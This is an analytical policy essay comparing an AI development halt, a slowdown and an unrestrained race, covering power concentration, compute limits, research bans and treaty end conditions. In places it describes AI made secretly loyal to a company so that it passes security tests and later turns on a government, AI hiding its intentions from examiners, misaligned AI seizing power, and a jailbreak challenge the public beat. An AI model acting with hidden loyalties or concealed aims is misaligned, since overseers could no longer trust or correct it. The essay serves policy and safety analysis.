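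China might not want the deal. The scenario assumes that Chinese leaders will believe they are losing the race and welcome an enforced tie. According to the blog post, China is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, so its leaders may not feel they need a deal. The co-author accepted that this would weaken the argument, but said the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up.

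Davidson worries about the terms that would attract China to Plan A, which would bring it level in algorithms and much closer in compute. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the chips, China would be in a far better position to win, and Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A overall, judging that it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

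### The enforcement a slowdown still needs

Krier calls Plan A central planning by "a cadre of elites". The AI Futures Project replies that more companies and countries would have a say than they do now, and that anyone could check the evidence behind a ban. It acknowledges that governments would be more involved in AI than they are today. Plan A would use much of the same machinery as a halt.

| Task | MIRI's draft halt | Plan A |
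|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Register and monitor all but small clusters | Find about 98.5 per cent and move them to inspected sites |
| New chips | Follow them from the factory to monitored sites | Sell only to licensed buyers, under joint control |
| Training | Ban large runs | Allow them under a rising ceiling and publish the details |
| Research | Ban some of it and interview researchers | Publish it and ban the most dangerous methods |
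| Shutting down chips remotely | The council must agree | Either government can act alone |

A slowdown could do without most of the restrictions on teaching and publishing, which are among the most intrusive parts of a halt. It would need more enforcement in other respects. The number of chips to watch would grow enormously. Alexander also describes closely monitored economic zones for AI-driven industry, because a country whose economy grew much faster than its rival's could eventually crush that rival.

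Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years to prepare. The estimate that investigators could find 98.5 per cent of chips may be optimistic, because it would leave about 300,000 chips unaccounted for, less than a third of the number that Koopmanschap and Barten expect.

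The equipment could also threaten privacy. Devices on data centre cables would give governments physical access to the data passing through. According to the blog post, this would mean access to almost everything in an economy run on AI. The plan includes a guarantee that some services will not keep users' data. But the plan, as the post describes it, would cap the chips that carry this guarantee at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while allowing up to 100 billion without it. If both reached their caps, the guarantee would cover about one chip in a million.

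The AI Futures Project answers that the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and that the devices would let the public and other countries see it too. A commenter on the blog post objected that the government can now demand recorded conversations only if it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, so direct access to the hardware would go substantially further. The co-author who answered the post offered to protect far more of the chips and even to drop the ban on downloadable models, and thought Plan A would still work. They conceded that dropping the ban would probably lead to terrorists eventually engineering pandemics, though better defences might prevent the worst.

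## Would a halt concentrate power more than the AI race does?

A halt and a slowdown would both give governments new powers over chips and the people who use them. Supporters of a halt defend these powers mainly by comparing them with the risks of continuing the AI race. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their draft agreement for authoritarian ends, including its provisions for centralising AI infrastructure, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. But they think the default path carries "far greater authoritarianism risk", because the one to ten people they expect to control the first superintelligence might gain unmatched economic, military or technological power. If no one builds a superintelligence, there is time to set up institutions that could govern it.

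Barnett and Scher add that they see no safe path through superintelligence without some coordinated control over AI development, because they do not expect defences to keep up with everything superintelligent systems could do. If they are right, the choice is between different kinds of control. But when they favour a treaty over a halt imposed by the winner of the race, they are comparing only kinds of halt, and a critic who opposes any halt will want to know how a treaty compares with no halt.

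MIRI's own publications are hard to reconcile on whether a halt would concentrate power more than the AI race does. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher rated the risk of lock-in as middling both for a halt and for light regulation, the scenario closest to the present. Six months later, they and two colleagues called the risk far greater on the default path than under a halt. They may expect light regulation to turn into a national project, for which the risk was rated high, or the middle category may be very broad. Either way, the table of ratings supports their reply less than its wording suggests.

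### How the race could lead to a coup

The most detailed account of how AI could concentrate power is *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Seizing a country has always taken the help of many people, such as soldiers, police and officials, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. *AI-enabled coups* argues that advanced AI could do these people's work, so a very small group, or even one person, might be able to take over an established democracy.

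Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company with 20,000 chips, is winning an unrestrained race. It automates its research, and its AI begins to improve much faster than its competitors'. Its chief executive now commands an AI workforce larger than any human staff, and none of these workers will resign or talk to a journalist. The report describes three ways this could lead to a coup.

In the first, a president buys Larkfield's systems to replace soldiers and civil servants, and has the systems built to obey the president personally. The president can then have illegal orders carried out without relying on people who might refuse.

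Alternatively, Larkfield's chief executive could make the AI secretly loyal to Larkfield. Military robots might pass every security test and then turn on the government once the army depended on them. Because AI would be building the next generation of AI, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next with few human engineers able to notice.

A third possibility, which requires no hidden loyalty, is that Larkfield keeps its best models to itself and uses them to plan strategy, persuade people, break into computers and design weapons. It would gain influence step by step until it was strong enough to take the rest by force.

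A halt on MIRI's terms would block the step that all of these stories share, because it would stop development before AI could automate AI research. It would also make exclusive access less valuable, since no company could pull far ahead. It would do less to constrain a president already in office, who could still replace some officials with existing AI. How much that matters depends on how capable AI is when the halt begins.

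Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend other precautions. They say AI companies should set rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several independent groups, and governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. None of this requires an international inspectorate, and MIRI compares a halt with the default path, not with a race in which people take such precautions. But people might not take them. A company in a race may think it has no time for audits, and a chief executive who is planning a coup will not choose to have one done.

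The essay *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* is more pessimistic about institutions. In its scenario, DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. Democracy relies on a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage, but whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat any opposition. The essay concludes that the result would by default be a global dictatorship in practice, whether a democracy or a totalitarian state built the superintelligence first. Alignment pessimists also say that it does not matter who builds superintelligence, but they expect it to obey nobody, whereas the essay assumes that it will obey whoever controls it.

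### A danger that requires alignment to work

MIRI's reply to its critics also assumes that a superintelligence would do what its developer intends, even though MIRI does not believe this. When Barnett and Scher describe how an American national project might come to dominate the world, they write that its superintelligence would first have to be "miraculously" aligned with its developer's intentions.

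Let *a* be the chance that a race produces a superintelligence that obeys its owners, and *g* the chance that those owners then make themselves permanent rulers. The race's risk of permanent tyranny is then *a* × *g*. If *t* is the chance that a halt leads to permanent tyranny, a halt concentrates power less than the race only if *a* × *g* is greater than *t*.

Suppose an obedient superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of producing a dictator (g) and a halt has a 5 per cent chance (t). Someone who puts the chance of alignment at 90 per cent gets an 18 per cent risk of tyranny from the race, more than three times the risk from the halt. A pessimist who puts the chance of alignment at 5 per cent gets a 1 per cent risk from the race, a fifth of the risk from the halt, and so has to agree with the critics that a halt is the likelier route to a human dictatorship. Even if an obedient superintelligence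 were certain to produce a dictator, the pessimist's risk from the race would rise only to 5 per cent, the same as the risk from the halt.

A pessimist who sees a 95 per cent chance of losing control would still want the halt, because that risk matters far more than a difference of a few percentage points in the risk of tyranny. The reply about authoritarianism therefore adds almost nothing to the pessimist's own case. It is an argument for people who expect alignment to succeed, and they should take it seriously, because the better they think alignment is going, the more likely they should think it is that somebody will soon command an obedient superintelligence.

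Optimists can resist it by disputing g. If small laboratories could catch up with the leaders, as Quintin Pope hoped, g might be only 3 per cent, and the race would then carry a 2.7 per cent risk of tyranny, less than the halt would. For optimists, the answer therefore depends on whether the race would leave several groups at the frontier or only one. The coup report gives reasons to expect only one, at least for a while, if the leader is the first to automate its research.

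The same point raises a question about MIRI's table, which rates the national project as high for both loss of control and lock-in. If lock-in means rule by people, the two can't both be very likely, because an AI that has taken power for itself is not keeping a government in office. The ratings are consistent if "high" means at least a substantial chance, or if each rating assumes that the project has avoided the other dangers. Someone who thought loss of control very likely and used overall probabilities would have to rate lock-in under the project lower.

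### What pessimists can say for themselves

Pessimists can reject the comparison because they agree with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody can win the race. There would be no dictator if AI killed everyone, but that is not a reason to prefer the race. On this view, the concentration of power that critics of a halt warn about is at most a drawback of surviving.

Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, made a similar distinction on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that a person who could steer a superintelligence would be enormously powerful, and called this a separate concern from the risk to humanity's existence. He also questioned whether it makes sense to say that anyone can control a superintelligence.

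A pessimist about alignment can consistently fear human dictators too, because a coup might not require a superintelligence. AI that is too weak to escape its owners may still be capable and obedient enough to run a police force. A pessimist could therefore expect alignment to hold for the next few years, long enough for a coup, and fail later. In the pessimist's view, if the new ruler kept improving the AI, it would eventually slip out of control. If the ruler understood this danger, the sensible course would be to stop AI development everywhere else by force, which would be a halt run by a dictator.

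A comment on the LessWrong page for *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power instead. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and they could not easily have human staff watching it at the same time. If so, a coup attempt mostly reduces the chance that nobody takes over, rather than the chance that AI does. Pessimists could then count every would-be dictator as another way of losing control, and the coup report would support their case without their having to assume that the dictator succeeds. The comment acknowledges that alignment would seem to be working if the AI took over a country and handed it to the person who had asked.

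The pessimists' remaining argument is that a halt would give people time to deal with concentrated power. Scher and colleagues list it among the problems people would need to address during a halt even if alignment turned out to be easy. They expect world leaders to want years for this, and suggest that leaders might make progress on it a condition for lifting the restrictions. Leaders would have good reason to do so, because a halt that achieves its purpose ends with people knowing how to build an obedient superintelligence, which one group could then use to rule everyone else.

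A halt therefore postpones the question of who should control superintelligence, in the hope of a better answer. Scher and colleagues mention one possible answer, a single AI project under global monitoring. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says such a project could make AI development more democratic. But it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation between governments and, if it succeeded, could become powerful relative to any one member state. It would still be better than a race won by ten people at one company, provided it was accountable to a larger group.

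### Would governments give up a halt before it became a tyranny?

Some people who favour a pause think the critics overestimate what governments would tolerate to stop AI. They find it hard to imagine Western countries accepting near-total surveillance or foreign domination. If maintaining the halt came to require tyranny, they argue, people and governments would almost certainly let AI development resume. On this view, campaigning for a halt barely raises the risk of tyranny, even if a permanent halt would need a totalitarian world government to enforce it.

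Critics reply that totalitarianism is not rare. Totalitarian governments ruled Germany, the Soviet Union and China in the last century, and about a quarter of the world's people now live in closed autocracies. Governments have also grown much larger over the past two hundred years, and political organisation has moved from tribes to nation states and international bodies. These facts make a global tyranny harder to dismiss as impossible, but they do not show that an agreement about AI chips would cause one. None of the historical cases began with a treaty that every government was free to leave.

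A bigger difficulty is that the argument relies on governments giving up the halt when keeping it would require tyranny. In a hundred hypothetical futures with a halt, suppose that keeping it eventually requires tyranny in 20, and that governments give it up in 18 of those. Tyranny then occurs in only two futures, but the race resumes in 18. If a race carries a 60 per cent chance that people lose control of AI, that adds about 11 futures in which they do. A supporter cannot assume that governments will abandon the halt when estimating the risk of lock-in and then assume that they will keep it when estimating the risk of losing control.

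The argument also concerns the interests of governments, which don't always match those of their citizens. A government would have strong reason to leave an agreement that let foreigners dominate it, but also strong reason to stay if it was using the chip controls against its own opposition.

### The record of nuclear and chemical inspectors

Existing inspection bodies, on which MIRI models parts of its draft, offer some evidence about how people abuse such powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, runs cameras and sensors around the clock at a growing number of sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the model for the draft's challenge inspections.

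Neither the IAEA nor the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the chemical inspections, has become anything like a world government. They have no soldiers and depend on their members for money and access. Their usual problem has been weakness. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. In the chemical convention's first 25 years, no member asked for a challenge inspection.

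The best-known abuses came from a powerful member state. After the Gulf War of 1991, a United Nations commission inspected Iraq's weapons programmes. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, and the UN replaced the commission later that year. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the OPCW. American officials accused Bustani of mismanagement, while he blamed American opposition to bringing Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, a step that might have complicated the case for war. An international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the following year.

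These episodes give little support to the fear that an agency would escape its members' control. They fit the critics' other fear, that it would serve its strongest members, fairly well. Under MIRI's draft, the United States could no longer arrange a dismissal without China's agreement. But both countries would also use their own intelligence services to verify compliance, so the kind of spying alongside inspectors that caused a scandal in Iraq would be an official part of the system.

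This record offers little reassurance. There are only a few such bodies, and outsiders learn of secret abuses only when someone exposes them. The powers also differ, since chips have far more uses than uranium and the draft's technical body would control research as well. It would test new models and keep the detailed results secret unless its head judged their release necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. Most importantly, the existing bodies may have done little harm because they have so little power to compel anyone. Stopping AI development everywhere would require a stronger agency than anyone has yet run.

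The behaviour of international inspectors is even weaker evidence about domestic repression, because governments would enforce the research ban with their own police and courts.

### Changing one rating in MIRI's table

Neither the arithmetic nor the historical record settles how much a halt would concentrate power. In Barnett and Scher's table, no scenario had a lower rating than the halt for any danger, so the halt came out best or joint best under every ranking. To see what would follow if the critics were right, we can raise the halt's rating for lock-in from mid to high and leave all the other ratings unchanged.

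As before, low counts as 1, mid as 2 and high as 3, and lower totals are better. The letters c, m, w and l are the weights a person gives to loss of control, misuse, war and lock-in. The middle column below gives the general totals. The last column gives the totals for someone who shares thedavidsj's view that a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction. Out of ten points of weight, this person gives six to lock-in, two to loss of control and one each to misuse and war.

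| Scenario | Weighted total | Total for weights of 2, 1, 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---:|
| Halt, with lock-in raised to high | c + m + w + 3l | 22 |
| US national project | 3c + m + 3w + 3l | 28 |
| Light regulation | 3c + 3m + 2w + 2l | 23 |
| Mutual sabotage | 2c + m + 3w + 2l | 20 |

The halt does worse than an alternative when the halt's total is higher. The national project's total minus the halt's is 2c + 2w, which is never negative, so the halt does at least as well. For light regulation the difference is 2c + 2m + w − l, so light regulation does better than the halt if l is greater than 2c + 2m + w. Mutual sabotage does better than the halt if l is greater than c + 2w.

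In the example, c + 2w is 4 and l is 6, so mutual sabotage wins. Light regulation narrowly loses because it would need l to be above 7. With the original rating, the halt would have scored 16 and come first. The change matters little to an alignment pessimist who puts seven points on loss of control and one on each of the others. For that person, the halt's total rises from 11 to 12, and the next best scenario still scores 20. The two people now accept the same ratings but choose different policies because they rank the dangers differently, which the one-remedy argument was supposed to rule out.

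The ranking now also depends on the numbers assigned to the ratings, whereas the original result held for any numbers in the right order. If high counts as 10 instead of 3, the person who fears tyranny gives the halt 64 points, light regulation 44 and mutual sabotage 27, so the halt drops from second place to third.

MIRI replies to the critics that a race between private companies would leave a handful of people in charge of the world. If so, light regulation deserves a high rating for lock-in too. Its total then exceeds the halt's by 2c + 2m + w, so the halt again does at least as well under every ranking. But someone who expects alignment to fail has little reason to raise that rating, because companies cannot rule the world with an AI they do not control.

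The reply does not show that a halt is better than mutual sabotage. As long as threats of sabotage work, nobody builds a superintelligence, so no small group can command one, and the risk of lock-in stays at mid. Barnett and Scher doubt that the threats would work for long, but someone who fears permanent tyranny enough could accept the high risk of war and still prefer sabotage to a halt.

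## Could the restrictions stay narrow and come to an end?

The threat a halt poses to freedom depends partly on how many people and machines its rules cover and how long they last. A ten-year agreement about large data centres would be much less useful to a would-be dictator than a permanent authority over everyone's computers. Scher and colleagues want the narrower kind, and their draft does not restrict home computers or most science. Critics expect it to grow into the wider kind, because AI keeps getting cheaper and because nobody knows what would persuade governments to lift the restrictions.

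### Why fixed limits weaken

The draft limits the compute used to train a model, although the danger comes from what the finished model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given capability falls threefold each year.

At that rate, the compute needed to train a given model falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3). A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, the level at which the draft's ban begins, would then take 10²² FLOP, the level below which training runs are not monitored. An approved run just under the ban's threshold could then produce a model that would take about 10²⁶ FLOP today.

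The smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch shrinks at the same rate. The draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower that limit to about five chips after one year and to a single chip after two and a half.

Newer estimates are mostly higher, but less certain. Peter Barnett of MIRI gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models of similar ability and finds a median fall of about tenfold a year, but it has few data points and describes the method as quite unreliable.

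| Source | Yearly fall in training compute | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to become 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Barnett | 3 to 60 times | 1.1 to 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 10 times (range 2 to 400) | 2 years (range 9 months to 6.6 years) |

Progress also sometimes comes in sudden jumps that don't show up in averages. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would. A steady decline would give governments time to lower the limits, but a breakthrough like that might come with little warning.

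The decline might be slower under a halt. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Both save more compute in larger training runs. Developers were increasing the compute in their leading models about fourfold a year, so some of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from growing scale. If an agreement stopped training runs from growing, these gains might shrink too. This evidence involves extrapolation and ends in 2023, so designing an agreement around it would be rash.

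Nobody knows where the decline would end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher) uses an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs to argue that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million at the time. The draft's ban begins at the same figure. If he is right, the limit would eventually permit the kind of AI the agreement is meant to prevent, unless someone lowered it.

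### Hanson's argument that controls must keep spreading

Governments could keep lowering the limits, but each reduction would bring more computers under inspection. The economist Robin Hanson argued in September 2026 that this process has no obvious end. Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the past four years, or ten-thousandfold in total. As costs fall, more companies and countries can afford AI of any given power, and regulators who want to control it have to watch all of them.

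The restrictions might begin with specialised chips and data centres, but would later have to cover other hardware. They would then extend to software, since no natural line separates AI from other programs that help people do things, and AI designs very different from today's may turn out to work. Hanson adds that regulators tend to expand their remit even when technology and public opinion stay the same.

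Regulators could instead control only the most powerful systems at any given time and release older ones from the rules. Hanson replies that this would help only if the rules did not hold the leaders back much. If the leaders had to stop advancing, more and more developers would catch up and come under the rules too. Many countries would soon be involved, and the regulator would need the power to compel them, which most existing global bodies lack. Hanson concludes that this would in effect require a world government.

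Hanson's tenfold figure is for the cost of an answer, while the draft limits the compute used in training. The difference matters because better algorithms are only one reason answers get cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. That fall also reflects better hardware, pricing decisions and small models that learn by imitating large ones. For downloadable models on a test of difficult science questions, better algorithms alone cut the price by a factor of about 3.2 a year, close to MIRI's figure for training.

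Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it. Using ten to a hundred times as much training compute cuts the cost of each use roughly tenfold. Some of the cheap answers in Hanson's data therefore depend on the kind of large training runs a halt would ban.

So Hanson probably overstates how quickly a limit on training would become useless. But once a dangerous model exists, the danger depends on how many people can afford to run it, so the cost of an answer is the right measure. His step from many regulated countries to a world government is weaker. Even if many more people could afford powerful AI, a handful of factories would still make the advanced chips, and the draft would control those factories.

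### Restricting research to spare home computers

MIRI's answer is to slow the research itself. Scher and colleagues accept that if present trends continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. If governments stopped research into more efficient training, dangerous models would stay expensive to train, and inspectors could continue to monitor only data centres. A research ban would also guard against approaches quite different from today's that might need far fewer chips.

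If the restrictions halved the pace of these gains, the hundredfold fall would take 8.4 years instead of 4.2, which is still much shorter than the decades MIRI thinks alignment may need. For the limits to last 42 years, the pace would have to drop to a tenth. Scher guesses informally that a legal ban would leave between 1 and 10 per cent of frontier research, which might be enough if progress fell in proportion. But progress would probably fall by less, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

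This answer would restrict people's freedom to study and publish. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Matthew Barnett points out that better algorithms come mostly from small-scale work, such as laboratory experiments and ideas people share online. He argues that stopping this work would require an unprecedented monitoring system and police who suppress "what is ordinarily considered free speech".

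MIRI hopes the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, although they might have to be fairly broad within it and might expand to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. MIRI partly concedes Hanson's point about boundaries here, because the list of forbidden subjects would grow as the field changed. But under MIRI's version governments would watch thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, while Hanson argues that they would end up watching almost everyone who owns a computer. Most people would therefore be much freer than in Hanson's scenario, though AI researchers would be much less free than they are now.

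### When using a model becomes the danger

Interviews and legal penalties work on human researchers. They would be much less effective if AI systems did the research, because anyone with enough chips could use a model to look for better algorithms without hiring a specialist.

Scher and colleagues write that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people use it as well as what they train, which would require "more invasive measures". Peter Barnett writes that inspectors could either look for forbidden work, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, or check that chips ran only approved models. The second method would reveal less about users. Either method would have to cover every cluster that could run the dangerous model, however small.

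Deleting the model would not solve the problem. Ordinary training creates many copies on different chips, and the best downloadable models are only about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable hard drive. Peter Barnett therefore wants governments to stop before anyone trains such a model, but warns that nobody knows how to tell when that point is near.

Recent evidence suggests it is close. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI still considers people central to AI development, as Udinmwen (2026) reports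 in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how AI had affected research at Anthropic and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If so, AI had raised the pace of progress by more than 50 per cent, or by more than 15 per cent at the bottom of METR's range. These figures are hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

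METR also tests publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. On tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have reached task lengths of up to 27 hours of skilled human work. They do worse when the work requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

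AI has begun to speed up AI research a good deal, though people still choose what to study and judge the results. Even this much help makes it risky to leave use of the best models mostly unrestricted, as the draft does. Governments that negotiated a halt in 2027 should expect either to control how people use those models or to withdraw them and leave only weaker ones in service. Controlling use would be more intrusive than the halt MIRI designed, and withdrawing the models would give up more of the benefits.

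### A test of narrow drafting

A law could ban systems according to what they can do instead of counting FLOP, so that better algorithms could not make it out of date. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, takes this approach. It would outlaw systems that already match human abilities across many tasks, systems that people could easily modify to do so, and systems capable of planning and carrying out the overthrow of humanity.

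The bill goes further by banning "precursor" traits, which it defines as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that AI companies already have such systems. It cites the bill's sponsors, who said when they announced it that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the listed traits. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

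Defenders could answer, and a court might agree, that a model automates research only if it can do the whole job, which METR's results suggest no public model can. But a prosecutor could point to the 46 per cent of tasks that OpenAI's agents finish by themselves, or argue that doubling the pace of progress counts as greatly accelerating it. A developer who could face up to 20 years in prison should not have to guess which reading a court will choose. Reason's criticism is fair as a point about the drafting, even though the sponsors may want to stop some existing systems.

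Casar has since proposed a narrower "skinny bill" that would target only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Someone would still have to define that term, which the original bill uses once and never explains. OpenAI's agents went from completing a quarter of these research tasks to nearly half within seven months, but those figures don't show when assistance becomes self-improvement.

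With a FLOP limit, developers know in advance what is legal, but the limit becomes a worse guide to danger every year. A limit on abilities stays relevant, but abilities are hard to predict before training, so developers could break the law if a model turns out more capable than they expected. MIRI's draft sets a FLOP limit and adds research restrictions to keep it meaningful. The American bill limits abilities, and its definitions are so broad that they may already cover products on sale.

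### Would anyone lift the restrictions?

If the halt lasted only a few years, its restrictions would have less time to widen. But the American bill sets no deadline for the safety rules that would end its halt on advanced development. The new agency writing those rules could also make them so strict that development never resumed.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett put the chance at 10 to 50 per cent that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Some temporary bans on technology have ended quickly. Scientists paused certain genetic engineering experiments in 1974, for example, and later resumed them. Other bans became permanent. A 1958 suspension of nuclear tests above ground led to the 1963 test ban treaty, and many countries' bans on human cloning remain in force. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear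 programme for three months, then made the suspension part of a plan to close all its nuclear power stations. The United States never banned new nuclear plants, but its nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements.

Matthew Barnett thinks that a halt on AI would continue by default because nobody can prove that a new system is safe. The main fear is that an AI might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely, and he doubts that developers could rule that out within decades. People with other reasons to keep the halt, such as workers who feared for their jobs, would help to extend it. Governments could also hesitate to end it because of the sudden jump in AI that Belrose feared would follow.

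He argues that the harm from waiting would grow with time. Each extra year of safety research would bring less benefit, while people would go on missing out on greater wealth and new medicines. As training became cheaper, only a global police state might be able to keep the halt going. Such a state could also leave lasting habits of distrust and corruption, much as decades of communist rule still influence voting in eastern Germany.

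These claims are in some tension. Matthew Barnett also argues that any country could become immensely rich by breaking the agreement, just as some become tax havens although most governments would like to stop them. If the temptation is that strong, a halt is more likely to collapse than to last indefinitely. He accepts that this may be an argument that an indefinite halt is infeasible, not that it would be harmful. Both dangers are real, but someone who gives more weight to the danger of collapse has to give less to the danger of a halt that never ends.

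An alignment pessimist would also deny that it is a fault for the restrictions to continue by default. The pessimist thinks nobody should build a superintelligence unless someone can show that it would be safe. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year stop might substantially reduce the danger but might not be enough, so governments should prepare for a long one and shorten it if they can. Hanson calls the word "pause" misleading because he sees little sign that people are about to get much better at controlling AI.

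### Deciding when a halt should end

MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of successful alignment research and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. These conditions address the right danger but are hard to apply, because researchers might agree about a method without ever having tried it on a system as capable as the ones they worry about. Hanson observes that people mostly learn to control things by practising on examples, and a halt would prevent those examples from existing. The draft's exceptions for safety tests could help a little, but governments would have to decide how dangerous a test system to allow.

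Past treaties offer little guidance on how to end a halt. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke examines eight agreements or groups of agreements on weapons and the environment. None sets conditions for ending because it has succeeded, and they mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave. Finke then compares possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training, which would ideally track the danger accurately, be easy to verify, leave governments some independence and have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedents, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research tracks the danger much better, but governments might never agree on whether there had been enough.

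One of Finke's examples shows how a clear test can mislead. Developers paid testers to try to make an AI system produce harmful answers. After 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had allowed development to resume based on the first result, governments would have relaxed the limits for a system that outsiders could defeat in days. Counting accidents involving AI would be no more reliable, since someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause accidents deliberately.

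Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, including protection against rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

This would reverse the default that Matthew Barnett fears. Under MIRI's draft, the restrictions continue unless the governing council agrees to change them, although any member may leave. Suppose the United States and China review a halt five times, and at each review each government has an independent 80 per cent chance of wanting to continue. If both must agree to continue, the halt has a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of surviving each review and about an 11 per cent chance of surviving all five. If both must agree to stop, its chance of surviving all five is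 about 82 per cent, or (1 − 0.2 × 0.2)⁵. Real governments would respond to some of the same evidence, so their decisions would not be independent. Even so, whether the halt is short or very long could depend on which outcome requires agreement.

Finke's version suits people who fear an endless halt more than an early end. It also assumes a limit on compute without MIRI's broader research ban, so AI would keep improving. At MIRI's rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall threefold a year, or about 240-fold in five years. Unless someone lowered the limit, it would have lost most of its effect by the time it expired. Developers who expected the agreement to end could also spend the last year or two preparing to resume at full speed.

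Under Finke's proposal, a country could leave early if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Several arms treaties have similar clauses, and the United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other governments still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid. Finke suggests four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began building one. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, which seems safer if the country that leaves already has large data centres, because it could start training as soon as the notice period ended.

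## What the threat of force adds to the risk

Under MIRI's draft agreement, members could attack a country that tried to build superintelligence, whether it had left the agreement or never joined. Supporters of a halt hope that members would never have to carry out this threat, but even an unused threat can go wrong, so a halt that relied on it would bring some risk of war.

### What campaigners have proposed

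The best-known call for force is an article Yudkowsky wrote for TIME in March 2023. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to make it clear that "allied nuclear countries are willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

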